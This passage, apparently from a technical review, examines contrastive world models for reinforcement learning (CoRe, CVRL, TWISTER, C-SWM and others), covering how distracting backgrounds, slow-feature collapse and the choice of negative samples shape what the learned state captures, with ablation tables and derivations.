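CoRe, the model of Srivastava and colleagues, makes a smaller change to the RSSM. It applies the image loss to the prior state, whereas Dreamer and CVRL apply theirs to the posterior. A small network maps the prior to a 50-dimensional vector, and the loss requires this vector to match the encoding of the next frame. The model must match each prediction to its image among the 1,024 in the batch, and each image to its prediction.

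In Dreamer, the KL term is the only part of the image objective that trains the model to predict. In CoRe, the contrastive term also trains the model to predict, and the KL term is a small addition with a weight of 0.01. Srivastava and colleagues compared CoRe with a version that contrasts the posterior, training each with five values of the KL weight and five seeds per value. CoRe's returns varied less with the weight than the posterior version's, and they were still reasonable when the weight was zero.

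That is the cleanest available comparison of current-frame and future-frame contrast, since everything else stays the same. It shows that prediction makes training less sensitive to the choice of settings. It is much weaker evidence that prediction gives a better agent at the best setting, and in the 2023 experiments with Kinetics video, current-frame contrast tended to do better.

CoRe also predicts the reward and the action that led from one state to the next. It learns its policy with SAC on recorded experience rather than imagined rollouts, so it avoids the difficulty that contrastive models have with long predictions.

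The main test used the Distracting Control Suite at medium difficulty, with the background, camera and colours changing at once. Srivastava and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds and used random crops for all models. The table shows the mean return over six tasks for CoRe and for variants that lack one or more of its ingredients. The three middle columns mark which ingredients each variant has.

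| Model | Memory | Contrast | Latent dynamics | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with random crops | | | | 89 |
| Recurrent SAC | yes | | | 198 |
| Recurrent SAC with dynamics | yes | | yes | 244 |
| Reconstruction twin of CoRe | yes | | yes | 147 |
| CURL | | yes | | 223 |
| Recurrent CURL | yes | yes | | 232 |
| CoRe | yes | yes | yes | 480 |

A version of CoRe that differed only in using a reconstruction loss for images scored less than a third as much as CoRe. It also scored about 100 points less than a recurrent agent with a dynamics model but no image loss. Ma and colleagues found the same ordering on most tasks in their CVRL ablations.

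Neither memory nor contrast alone explains CoRe's result. Giving CURL a recurrent state added 9 points. Adding contrast to the recurrent agent with dynamics added 236 points, about doubling its return. On cartpole-swingup, though, the recurrent agent with dynamics scored 430 without contrast, more than CoRe's 354.

CoRe's mean score had risen to 684 after 1 million steps. Its lead over CURL was larger when the moving distractions were harder. At 500,000 steps, CoRe scored 586 to CURL's 391 on the easy setting and 307 to CURL's 95 on the hard one.

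Most of CoRe's drop in mean return, to 480 in the medium setting, seems to come from changes to the camera and colours. With plain backgrounds, its mean return at 500,000 steps was 853. With 60 training videos and no other distraction, it averaged 855 across the six tasks on unseen videos, while CURL's average fell from 859 to 525 under the same change. However, the medium setting has only eight training videos, and CoRe averaged 665 with two, so some of the drop is probably a failure to generalize from few clips.

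### Why memory might matter

Srivastava and colleagues also built a version of CoRe without recurrence. It still predicts the future contrastively, but it takes a stack of three frames as input instead of keeping a recurrent state. Its returns under the combined distractions were clearly lower than the recurrent version's.

They attribute this to the difficulty of the negatives. A recurrent network changes its state only a little at each step, even early in training, so its predictions for neighbouring moments are similar and the model must learn fine differences to tell them apart. A network without memory might map two neighbouring frames to distant points just because the camera has moved, which makes the contrastive task too easy. As evidence, they report that CoRe did as well or better on most tasks when all negatives came from the same episode. The exception was the reacher, whose target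 stays in one place for the whole episode.

The test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a longer memory could average over disturbances such as a swinging camera or a hidden limb. Three frames show the robot's speed but don't help much with these disturbances. Recurrent SAC, which has no contrastive loss and therefore no negatives, did much better than ordinary SAC in the table above, so at least some of the benefit of memory doesn't depend on contrast.

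In another ablation, CoRe did much worse with only forward contrastive prediction than with reward and action prediction added. Adding either one recovered much of the lost performance on every task except the reacher, where reward prediction mattered far more. This agrees with the results for TPC, which also needed a reward signal under natural video.

To find out which parts of the image the encoder uses, Srivastava and colleagues placed a network before it that multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1. The learned masks blocked out most of the background, even with all three distractions, and left the ball and cup visible. Adding the network did not change the returns, so they take the masks to show what the model was already doing. The masks show which pixels the encoder uses, but they don't test what the latent state contains.

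### A robot arm with distractions that stay put

The arm tests used Robosuite, a robotic manipulation simulator. An arm has 25 seconds to open a door, and each action moves its gripper. Srivastava and colleagues tested two arms, the Panda and the Jaco, and varied the colours and lighting, and in some tests the camera position too. These changed only between episodes. The variations were meant to resemble a real workshop, where the light depends on the time of day and somebody may have knocked the camera.

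CoRe matched or beat a recurrent CURL when the agent also received the arm's joint readings, and clearly beat it with the camera alone. In another camera-only comparison that included PSE, SAC with random crops and the reconstruction twin, CoRe did best in every setting with distractions. The pixel masks highlighted the bright lower edge of the door handle, the edges of the door and the base of the robot, which the agent needs to locate the door relative to itself.

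In theory, fixed distractions are the hardest kind for a future-frame objective to discard. CoRe's success suggests either that its other losses kept the state useful or that the agent could work with the lighting in its state. The returns alone don't show which explanation is right, and Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether the state recorded the lighting.

### Contrast with patches

All the models so far compare a state with a summary of a whole image. *Contrastive World Models*, by Bonnie Li, instead scores each patch of a later frame separately. The negatives for a patch are the patches at the same position in other frames.

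Averaging over the patches brings back some of the area weighting that makes reconstruction vulnerable. If the robot occupies a tenth of the patches, nine tenths of the terms concern the background. Unlike with reconstruction, though, an unpredictable background patch gives the model nothing to learn, and a predictable one can contribute at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, however bright or varied its pixels are.

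Li trained three agents with the same RSSM and policy learning method, so only the image loss differs. They are the patch model, Dreamer with reconstruction, and an agent that predicts future features without negatives. Each ran on finger-spin, cheetah-run and walker-walk for 1 million steps with three seeds.

With plain backgrounds, the three agents reached about the same level. That is better than contrastive versions of Dreamer did in 2019 and 2020, although there are only three tasks and the curves give no averages. With coloured balls bouncing behind the robot, the patch model matched or beat Dreamer on two of the three tasks, with the largest gain on cheetah-run, while the agent without negatives made almost no progress on any task. With colour Kinetics videos, the patch model was far ahead on all three tasks, and the other two agents barely learned.

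Li suggests that the patches are responsible, because distractors do not consistently help to predict local regions of a later frame. Bouncing balls are quite predictable, however, so this can't be the full explanation. The experiments include no version that contrasts whole images, which would be needed to show that patches made the difference, and none that contrasts the current frame, which would be needed to show that prediction did. Li also acknowledges that the tests are small, the architecture is old and the benchmark is heavily used. Each training step was much faster without a decoder, which is a clear practical gain.

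Other recent work changes the set of candidates the model must tell apart. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) adds a contrastive loss to LeWM, a model that learns without rewards by predicting the next frame's embedding. The loss applies to transitions between states and requires the model to distinguish candidates by their motion. One of its test settings, Cube-RB, repeats a cube-moving task with backgrounds that change from episode to episode, so comparing it with the original task isolates the effect of the background.

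### Action-conditioned contrast in a transformer

Contrasting future frames can also help when there are no visual distractions. In *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) built TWISTER, an agent whose world model is a transformer instead of a recurrent network. It keeps the image decoder and adds a contrastive loss. Given the current state and the sequence of future actions, the model must pick out the true frames over the next 10 steps from 1,024 randomly cropped candidates.

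They reasoned that predicting only the next video frame is too easy to teach a transformer much, because neighbouring frames are very similar. They tested on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, scoring random play as 0% and a human player as 100%.

| Variant | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| TWISTER | 162% | 77% |
| No contrastive loss | 112% | 44% |
| Contrast without the actions | 111% | 42% |
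| Contrast without random crops | 120% | 68% |
| DreamerV3's recurrent model instead of the transformer | 121% | 69% |

The means exaggerate the effect. In Gopher, TWISTER scored 22,234 and the variant without contrast scored 1,387, compared with 2,412 for a human. Gopher alone accounts for about 37 of the 50 points between the two means. The medians are less sensitive to a single game and still show a clear gain.

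Removing the actions eliminated the benefit. Without the player's upcoming moves as input, a model can't predict which frame comes 10 steps later, and the contrastive task becomes close to unsolvable. Rakelly and colleagues had shown in theory that an objective without actions can lose information needed for control, and this result is an example of how that loss hurts performance in practice. The best horizon was longer than Dreaming's three steps, though 15 steps did worse than 10.

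Burchi and Timofte also ran TWISTER on 20 control tasks, all with plain backgrounds, so it has no results with distractors. The contrastive loss raised the mean return from 728.7 to 801.8. Some of the largest gains came on tasks with thin poles, where reconstruction tends to miss objects, such as pendulum-swingup, where the return rose from 529 to 832. On cheetah-run the return stayed at about 694, perhaps because the decoder still had to reconstruct the floor.

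## When the background itself is predictable

In TPC's test with a new background at every step, the model could ignore the background because it was unpredictable. Most real backgrounds persist, which makes them easy to predict. Returns are not enough to tell whether the latent state has stored the background, so several groups have built small environments where they know the true state at every step and can check whether a probe recovers it from the latent state.

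### A dot in front of fixed noise

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, used 28 × 28 images of a single blurred dot in a square. A sequence has 17 frames, and each of the 16 actions between them moves the dot by up to 0.14 of the square's width. They laid either random pixel values or small photographs over the dot. This noise changes either at every frame or only between sequences.

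All the models have the same encoder, which turns an image into 512 numbers, and the same forward model. The forward model receives the first encoded frame and the actions, and has to predict the representations of the other 16 frames. Only the training loss differs:

- *Contrastive.* InfoNCE matches each predicted representation with the encoding of the true frame. The negatives are encodings from the same time step in other sequences.
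- *Variance-regularized.* This loss, called VICReg, minimizes the squared distance between prediction and encoding. Two penalties keep the 512 numbers varying across the batch and uncorrelated with one another. It uses no negatives.
- *Reconstruction.* A decoder redraws each frame from the predicted representation.
- *Inverse dynamics.* The model predicts the action from the encodings of two successive frames, and the forward model learns to predict the encodings.

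Sobal and colleagues trained all the models without rewards on 1 million sequences, froze them, and trained a linear probe to read the dot's position from the predicted representations. They tuned each method separately for every type and strength of noise, trying 100 settings each time.

When the noise changed at every frame, all the methods located the dot. When the noise stayed fixed, the contrastive and variance-regularized models failed to locate it, whether the noise was random pixels or photographs. Reconstruction kept working until the noise was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot, and inverse dynamics did well throughout.

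Only reconstruction failed in the control experiments. It does better here partly because the random noise has no structure to exploit. At a strength of 1.5, each noise pixel has a variance of about 0.19, so using one number of the representation to store one pixel lowers the squared error by about 0.19 per frame. Storing the dot's position takes two numbers and lowers the error by about 6. In a street scene, one number for overall brightness would lower the error by far more than 0.19. Reconstruction also depended more on tuning when the noise changed. With settings chosen for clean images, it failed on changing random noise, while the two latent-prediction methods handled it without retuning.

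The probe measures whether a linear layer can read the dot's position from the state, not how well an agent would act. These models also lacked the reward predictor that encourages a control agent's state to include task-relevant objects, so the experiment isolates the effect of the prediction loss.

### Why copying the noise gives a near-perfect loss

Suppose the encoder copies the noise from 512 of the 784 pixels and the forward model ignores the actions and returns its input unchanged. The noise is the same in every frame of a sequence, so every prediction is exactly right. Each sequence has its own noise, so the 512 copied values vary across the batch, and they are uncorrelated because the pixels are independent. All three terms of the variance-regularized loss are then essentially zero, even though the state contains no information about the dot.

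For the contrastive loss, Sobal and colleagues use a theorem from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Let $f$ give each image a representation of length 1, so that all representations lie on a sphere. As the number of negatives $M$ grows without limit,

$$\mathcal{L} - \ln M \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\big]\Big].$$

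Here $x$ and $y$ form a positive pair, $x^-$ is a negative, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a constant. The first term is lowest when the two members of each positive pair have identical representations, which Wang and Isola call *alignment*. The second is lowest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere, which they call *uniformity*. Copying the noise achieves both, because frames of one sequence share their noise, and Gaussian noise vectors, once scaled to length 1, point in every direction with equal probability.

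The loss is also very low with a realistic number of negatives. Two unrelated noise patterns of 512 numbers have a cosine similarity of about 0, give or take 0.04, while the positive has a similarity of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the positive's exponent is 10 and the others are close to 0. With 1,024 candidates, this gives a loss of about 0.05 nats, compared with 6.9 for random guessing. If the noise changes at every frame, copying it does no better than guessing, so the encoder has to use the dot.

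The dot's position could also identify the right frame fairly well. An encoder that located the dot to within a twentieth of the square's width would narrow 1,024 candidates to two or three. But a position is only two numbers, too few to spread representations evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, while the noise supplies hundreds of independent numbers. Once the noise has brought the loss down to 0.05, very little gradient is left for learning the dot's position.

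Sobal and colleagues say that these losses make a model focus on *slow features*, properties of the input that change little or not at all during an episode. Slow features were once a goal of this kind of training. When van den Oord and colleagues introduced CPC, they described slow features as "often more interesting", as Gulati and Nemenman (2026) note in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*. That paper reproduces the failure and repairs it by changing the negatives.

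### Three dots

In a second test, Sobal and colleagues removed the noise and gave each image three dots, one in each colour channel. The actions control the first dot. The second moves in the same way, but the model doesn't receive its actions. The third stays still for the whole sequence. The table shows the probe's root-mean-square error for each dot, in units of the square's width.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Still dot |
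|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Variance-regularized | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Sobal and colleagues conclude that the contrastive and variance-regularized models capture only the still dot. This is right for the variance-regularized model, whose errors on the moving dots are no better than an untrained network's. The contrastive model seems to capture a little more. Its error on the random dot is close to the supervised model's 0.180, which is about the lowest possible given the dot's starting position, and its error on the controlled dot is the same. A state that recorded both dots' starting positions but did not reflect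 the actions would produce this pattern, so the model's main failure may be in predicting the effects of actions.

A model shouldn't discard everything slow. The reacher's target, like the still dot, is a slow feature, and the agent has to find it. Inverse dynamics did well with fixed noise but loses the still dot, just as the inverse objective that Rakelly and colleagues tested lost the falling fruit. Reconstruction is the only unsupervised method in the table that keeps both the controlled dot and the still one.

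### Moving distractors and video without actions

A moving background can also be predictable. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) studies *exogenous noise*, which changes over time by its own rules. The agent's actions don't affect it, and it doesn't affect the agent's state. The paper's example is geese moving beside a path the agent has to follow.

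In their setting, an encoder learns from videos without actions or rewards. An agent then learns a task using the frozen encoder. They compared three ways to train the encoder. An *autoencoder* reconstructs the current frame, and *forward modelling* predicts the pixels of a later frame. In *temporal contrast*, a classifier predicts whether two frames come from the same video.

If the only noise is redrawn independently at each step, temporal contrast provably works. The number of videos it needs grows only polynomially with the number of hidden states and the length of an episode, and the same holds for forward modelling. The proof makes four assumptions:

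1. The videos cover every state that the agent can reach.
2. Whoever acted in the videos did not react to the noise.
3. The networks are able to represent the ideal solution.
4. Any two hidden states lead to measurably different futures.

The difference in the fourth assumption is never larger for temporal contrast than for forward modelling, and it can be much smaller, in which case temporal contrast needs more videos. But temporal contrast only has to learn a classifier, which is simpler than a model of whole images.

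With exogenous noise, no method that learns from video alone can guarantee that an encoder with a limited number of codes keeps the information the agent needs. The proof uses a world with many on–off switches, of which the agent controls one. In the videos, every switch keeps its setting two times out of three, so nothing indicates which one the agent controls. An encoder with too few codes to record all the switches must give some combinations the same code, and in at least one version of the world this loses the setting of the switch the agent controls. With 25 switches, even an encoder with 16 million codes can reduce the agent's return by more than 1% of the maximum, although two codes would be enough if they recorded the right switch. More video doesn't help, but recorded actions make the problem tractable.

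The bound does not apply to CVRL, TPC or CoRe, which all receive actions and rewards. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, avoid the bound with video alone by comparing videos of two agents that behave differently in the same environment. The part of the environment that the agents control changes differently in the two sets of videos, while the background follows the same rules in both. Their algorithm provably finds the controlled part if the two agents behave differently enough in every state, but they tested it only on a toy problem.

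#### Why contrast is more exposed than forward modelling

The lower bound applies equally to all the video methods, so Misra and colleagues built a smaller example to distinguish them. The world has one bit that belongs to the agent and one bit of noise, and both flip at every step of the recorded data. Each image shows both bits exactly, along with $l$ copies of the noise bit and $m - l$ copies of the agent's bit, and each copy is right 80% of the time. The encoder can record only one of the two bits.

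Under temporal contrast, either bit exposes half of the swapped frames. The loss is therefore the same whichever bit the encoder records, even if the noise takes up only a tiny part of the image. Forward modelling has to predict the whole of the next image, and its excess loss in nats is

$$\text{agent's bit: } \ln 2 + 0.193\,l, \qquad \text{noise bit: } \ln 2 + 0.193\,(m - l).$$

When two of the ten copies are noise, the excess is 1.08 nats for an encoder that records the agent's bit and 2.24 nats for one that records the noise. Forward modelling favours the agent's bit as long as fewer than half of the copies are noise. The same weighting by image area makes reconstruction fail against a large background, but it helps here because the noise covers little of the image. The contrastive loss favours neither bit, so the result depends on which is easier to learn.

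Misra and colleagues then tested the methods in a grid world, where an agent has to reach a key, and in two first-person shooting games. As noise, they drew ten coloured diamonds over the image. The diamonds start at random places in each episode and move along fixed, predictable paths. The agents learned their tasks with both temporal contrast and forward modelling when there were no diamonds, but temporal contrast failed completely when the diamonds were added. Forward modelling still worked in all three environments, though much less well in the grid world, and it did worse when the diamonds were larger or more numerous.

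Decoders trained on the frozen representations show what went wrong. The forward model's images still included the agent's surroundings, while the contrastive model's showed the diamonds but left out much of what the agent needed. ACRO, which learns to predict the agent's action from two frames, did best on every task, but it was the only method that had the recorded actions.

These experiments go further than a probe because they show that losing the content also ruins the policy. The policy learned from rewards, but the encoder was already frozen, so the rewards could not restore the content it had discarded. Rewards might restore that content in a Dreamer-style agent.

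### Slow-feature collapse without negatives

Models that use no negatives can fail in the same way. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model without negatives to predict at several time scales. Its loss contains a squared prediction error and a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues define an encoder as *slow-feature collapsed* when its output depends only on content that stays constant throughout an episode. Its representations still differ between episodes, unlike in the ordinary collapse that TPC guards against, so the encoder can fully satisfy a penalty that measures only their overall spread. They measure the degree of collapse by the share of the representation's variance that occurs within episodes, which falls to zero when collapse is complete.

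Sobal and colleagues had shown only that the loss reaches its minimum when the encoder copies Gaussian noise and the forward model returns its input unchanged. The new proof covers any background that varies continuously between episodes, and any penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of single representations. The encoder reads the background, converts it to a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and maps that number to the distribution the penalty requires. The background doesn't change within an episode, so the prediction error is also zero.

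This result extends to contrastive training. In Wang and Isola's limit, the contrastive loss is an alignment term plus a term that depends only on the overall distribution of the representations. So adding more negatives from the general pool of images cannot rule out the collapse.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues also ask whether the loss favours the background over other content. They prove that the prediction error is at least the variance of the next representation given the full state and the action. That variance is zero for a fixed background but not for an object that sometimes slips out of the gripper, so encoding the object raises the minimum error. A feature that the actions determine exactly, such as the position of an arm that moves without error, also has zero variance. The theorem doesn't favour either the background or such a feature, so which one the model encodes depends on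 training.

The errors in the three-dot test don't seem to follow the order that the theory predicts, contrary to the paper's claim. The controlled dot moves exactly as the actions dictate, so the theory predicts the same error for it as for the still dot. But the variance-regularized model's error was 0.066 on the still dot and 0.277 on the controlled one, about the same as its 0.273 on the random dot. The bound can't explain the gap between the still and controlled dots, so it must come from how the networks learn.

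#### Clocks, fans and shuffled video

A clock or a fan in the background moves predictably. Zhang, Terver and colleagues note that their theory does not separate this kind of distractor from a fixed background, because a model that captures the clock's motion can predict it without error. The diamonds of Misra and colleagues are a distractor of this kind. Their measure of collapse would also fail to detect the problem, because a state that encoded only the clock would vary plenty within each episode and still be useless for control.

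Shuffling a video's frames removes its motion but may preserve its slow features. Zhang and colleagues, who built StarWM, shuffle frames to separate the effect of visual clutter from that of predictable motion. But on most tasks, all the frames in an episode come from the same clip, so its colours and setting persist. Only the reacher task uses a random frame from a random clip at each step.

#### Evidence from robot data

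Inverse dynamics penalizes full collapse. If the representation never changes within an episode, two successive representations contain no information about the action between them. The action prediction error then can't fall below the variance of the actions, which is 1 after normalization, unless the actions can be predicted from the scene. With the weight of 50 that Zhang, Terver and colleagues used in one comparison, collapse adds 50 to the loss. This explains why the model trained with inverse dynamics encoded the dot against fixed noise, but the term doesn't penalize representations that also encode distractors.

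They tested this on DROID, a dataset of real robot arm recordings in which the scene, the lighting and the objects change with every episode. They trained models without the inverse-dynamics term, using five strengths of SIGReg and three seeds for each. In all 15 runs, the model stopped responding to actions. Replacing the true actions with those from another episode changed its predictions by less than 5%.

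At the strongest setting without the extra term, about 1% of the variance was within episodes, compared with 12% for a model with the term. Planned arm movements were scored on a scale where 0 means the arm stays still and 100 means it follows the expert's path. The model with the extra term scored 31, and the strongest setting without it ended at −81. No robot carried out these plans, and the scores come from only 16 clips.

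*Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* measures how a predictable background affects task success in simulation. In its Cube-RB setting, a different photograph in each episode replaces everything more than a metre from the camera. LeWM, which has the same kind of loss as H-JEPA, had to plan how to move the cube to match a goal image. It succeeded 74% of the time when trained on the original scene and 52% of the time when trained with the photographs. Training with the photographs also made its representations cluster by episode.

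Because LeWM learns without rewards, the size of this drop is weak evidence of how a Dreamer-style agent would perform. CoRe, which learned to predict both rewards and actions, could still open doors when the lighting and colours were fixed for each episode.

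## How the choice of negative samples changes what is learned

The contrastive model that lost the moving dot compared each prediction with frames from other sequences, each with its own noise. If the comparison frames had come from the same sequence, they would all have had the same noise, and copying it would not have helped the model pick out the right frame. Several groups have tried this change, which stops the model from relying on a fixed background but can also make it lose information the agent needs.

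### Two backgrounds and two positions

Suppose a robot stands on the left or right of the image, in front of a forest or the sea. The background stays the same for a whole episode while the robot moves, and the four possible images are equally common. The encoder can store only one bit, so it can record the background or the robot's position but not both.

The true image shows the robot on the left in front of the forest. The model gives equal probability to every candidate that matches what it has recorded and zero to the rest, so its loss is the logarithm of the number of matching candidates. InfoNCE approaches this value as the scores grow. The table gives the loss in nats for three sets of candidates.

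| Candidates | Nothing recorded | Background only | Position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True image and both sea images (other episodes) | 1.10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| True image and forest with robot on the right (same episode) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| All four images | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

When the negatives come from other episodes, recording the background is enough to identify the true image, and the loss is zero. An encoder that records only the robot's position cannot tell the true image from the one that shows the robot on the left by the sea, so its loss is ln 2. A one-bit encoder therefore does best by recording the background, and a two-bit encoder gains nothing by also recording the position.

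With negatives from the same episode, encoding the position bit solves the task, and encoding the background bit doesn't reduce the loss. With all four images, encoding either bit halves the loss, and encoding both reduces it to zero. If the encoder can encode only one bit, the loss doesn't determine which.

### CVRL's negatives

CVRL uses every other frame in the batch as a negative, as in the last row of the table. Ma and colleagues include frames from other sequences so that the model learns which features of the task stay the same while the visuals vary, and frames from other moments of the same sequence so that it learns the dynamics.

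The second reason fits the example, but the first seems backwards. A feature that is the same in every sequence can't help distinguish one sequence's frames from another's, but the background can.

Dreamer's batch of 50 sequences of 50 frames gives 2500 candidates, so a state that records nothing has a loss of ln 2500, or 7.8 nats. If each sequence has its own still background, recording it narrows the candidates to the 50 frames of one sequence and lowers the loss by 3.9 nats. Removing the other 3.9 nats requires information about the moment within the sequence, which the robot's pose can supply. Recording a still background therefore isn't enough to minimize CVRL's loss. But CVRL was tested with video backgrounds, and a video identifies the moment as well as the sequence.

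Ma and colleagues describe their sampling rule as very simple and suggest that a model could learn to choose its own negatives. None of their ablations changes the rule, so how the choice of negatives affects CVRL's results is unknown.

### An early test on speech

van den Oord and colleagues had already varied the negatives in 2018, in their speech experiments with CPC, where the speaker's voice plays the part of a still background. The model that reached 64.6% accuracy on speech sounds had negatives from several speakers, including other moments of the current recording. Without the current recording, accuracy fell to 57.3%. With negatives from the current recording alone, it was 65.2%.

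The drop to 57.3% seems to come from the change of voice. When all the negatives came from the same speaker, leaving out the current recording lowered the score by less than a point, from 65.5% to 64.6%. If every negative has a different voice from the positive, the model can rule the negatives out by voice alone. *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* (2019) makes the general point that negatives from the same sequence encourage the model to learn the speech sounds and not the speaker, because the speaker no longer helps to tell the candidates apart.

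This explains the accuracy on speech sounds, but it doesn't show that the representation lost information about the speaker's voice, because van den Oord and colleagues reported speaker recognition for only one version of the model.

### Objects that never move

The clearest early failure in a world model occurred without a distracting background. *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019) introduced C-SWM, a model whose state has a separate slot for each object in the image. A convolutional network turns the image into one map per object, and a smaller network turns each map into a short vector, which has two numbers in the simplest tests. A graph neural network, in which every slot can influence every other slot, then predicts how an action changes each vector. The model has no decoder and learns without rewards.

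It also uses a simpler contrastive loss than InfoNCE, with a single negative for each positive:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(\hat z_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) + \max\big(0,\; \gamma - H(\bar z, z_t)\big).$$

Here $H$ is a scaled squared distance between two states, averaged over the slots. The predicted next state is $\hat z_{t+1}$, the encoding of the true next image is $z_{t+1}$, and $\bar z$ is the encoding of a random image from the recorded data. The first term pulls $\hat z_{t+1}$ towards $z_{t+1}$. The second term, a *hinge loss*, pushes the current state away from $\bar z$ until their distance reaches the margin $\gamma = 1$. Beyond the margin this term is zero, so the negative has no effect on training.

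In the main tests, five objects sit on a 5 × 5 grid, and an action moves one of them by a square unless something blocks it. Kipf and colleagues scored the model by predicting ten steps ahead and checking whether the prediction was closer to the true state than to any of a set of other recorded states. C-SWM succeeded 99.9% of the time on both the flat and three-dimensional versions. A world model trained by reconstruction succeeded 6.5% and 4.0% of the time, respectively.

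In *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021) made two of the five objects immovable and changed nothing else. The ten-step score fell from 100% to 12%. The trained model located the two immovable objects but did not represent the movement of the other three.

This follows from the loss. The two immovable objects can occupy the grid in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, so with 1,000 recorded episodes of 100 steps, only about one random negative in 380 has them in the same places as the positive. The model can therefore satisfy the second term almost every time by encoding those two positions. It can also satisfy the first term perfectly, because the positions never change within an episode. Like the noise behind the dot, the immovable objects are slow features, but they are part of the task.

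Biza and colleagues fixed the model by drawing half of the negatives from other moments of the same episode. The immovable objects are in the same places in those images, so a state that records only their positions has a distance of zero from the negative and incurs the full penalty of 1. The ten-step score rose to 95% on the flat grid and 74% on the three-dimensional one. The model still recorded the positions of the immovable objects, because the other half of the negatives came from other episodes.

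These figures come from the paper's text, and its table differs slightly. The table gives 14.0% and 9.9% for the two failures, an average of 12%, and 95.8% and 68.2% for the repaired models. The 68.2% has a standard deviation of 18.4 points over 20 seeds, so the three-dimensional repair was not reliable. The conclusion is the same with either set of figures.

### Negatives from the same time step

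Biza and colleagues also tried a rule that takes each negative from a different episode but the same time step. They tested it on the Atari recordings of Pong and Space Invaders that Kipf and colleagues had used. Each recording covers ten random actions from the start of a game, so frames at step 2 look much like each other and unlike frames at step 9. With random negatives, the model can rule out many candidates just from how far the game has progressed, but this doesn't work when the negatives come from the same time step.

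The table gives the ten-step scores for models with three slots. The better settings are hyperparameters that another group found later.

| Game and settings | Random negatives | Time-aligned negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, original settings | 9.1% | 23.9% |
| Space Invaders, original settings | 17.0% | 37.6% |
| Pong, better settings | 19.0% | 22.7% |
| Space Invaders, better settings | 34.3% | 41.4% |

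Time alignment more than doubled the scores with the original settings, but the gain shrank to 4 points in Pong and 7 in Space Invaders with the better settings. Much of the original gain therefore came from compensating for poor tuning.

Drawing negatives from the same time step of other sequences works only when the time step carries information. It helped on Atari because all the recordings there began in the same way. If a recording can begin at any point in a game, frames at the same step have nothing special in common. The rule also does nothing about backgrounds that differ between episodes. The contrastive model that lost the moving dot used this rule.

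### The test has negatives too

Biza and colleagues collected new Atari data to break the link between time step and game progress. They let a trained agent play for a random number of steps, with half its moves random, and then recorded ten random actions. The ten-step score for ordinary C-SWM rose from 17% to 97% in Space Invaders and from 9% to 42% in Pong, although they had expected the more varied data to be harder to model.

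The test had become easier because the model has to choose between the true state and 99 states from other episodes, and the more the episodes differ, the less information it needs to choose correctly. A second score therefore uses rival states from the same episode. The table compares the two scores at ten steps for models with five slots.

| Game and training negatives | Rivals from other episodes | Rivals from the same episode |
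|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, random | 96.4% | 17.5% |
| Space Invaders, half from the same episode | 46.5% | 37.7% |
| Pong, random | 52.8% | 67.7% |
| Pong, half from the same episode | 27.0% | 54.5% |

Each recording has about ten states, so random guessing would score around 10% on the second test. The Space Invaders model that scored almost perfectly on the first test could barely distinguish one moment of a game from another. Training with same-episode negatives doubled its score on the second test and halved its score on the first.

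In Pong, the same-episode negatives lowered both scores at ten steps, so harder negatives don't always produce a better predictor. I don't expect any single mixture to suit every game.

High accuracy at picking the right candidate is poor evidence that a latent state contains what the agent needs to know, unless the candidates differ in those things. The same is true of a low InfoNCE loss, which also measures how well the model picks the right candidate.

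### CoRe and the reacher's target

The main test of same-episode negatives with a control agent is an experiment in CoRe. CoRe normally trains on 32 sequences of 32 frames, so taking negatives only from the same sequence reduced the number of candidates from 1,024 to 32. Returns stayed about the same or improved on every task except the reacher.

Every frame of a sequence shows the reacher's target in the same place, so encoding the target's position doesn't help to distinguish the right frame from negatives in the same sequence. Srivastava and colleagues think the state lost this position, which would leave the policy without a goal. They call this a key limitation of contrastive learning, but it is more precisely a limitation of same-episode negatives, since they also note that learning such constant information requires negatives from other episodes.

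They did not probe the state for the target, so only the returns support the explanation, but it is plausible. CoRe also learns to predict rewards and uses its value model's error to update the encoder, and both should favour keeping the target. Neither was enough here, perhaps because the reward carries little information about the target until the arm has touched it.

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the benefit of same-episode negatives on other tasks to the recurrent state, which makes neighbouring frames hard to tell apart, but their image cropping may also contribute. They cut each 100 × 100 image to 84 × 84 at a random position and keep that position for the whole sequence. There are 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions, so the crop alone could often be enough to distinguish a frame's sequence from the other 31. Like a still background, it offers a shortcut for rejecting negatives from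 other sequences but not those from the same sequence. They do not discuss this possibility, and no experiment isolates it.

However, same-episode negatives can't explain how CoRe copes with moving distractions. In its hardest tests, the video, the camera and the colours all change during an episode, so they still differ between candidates from the same episode.

### The moving dot and a real pendulum

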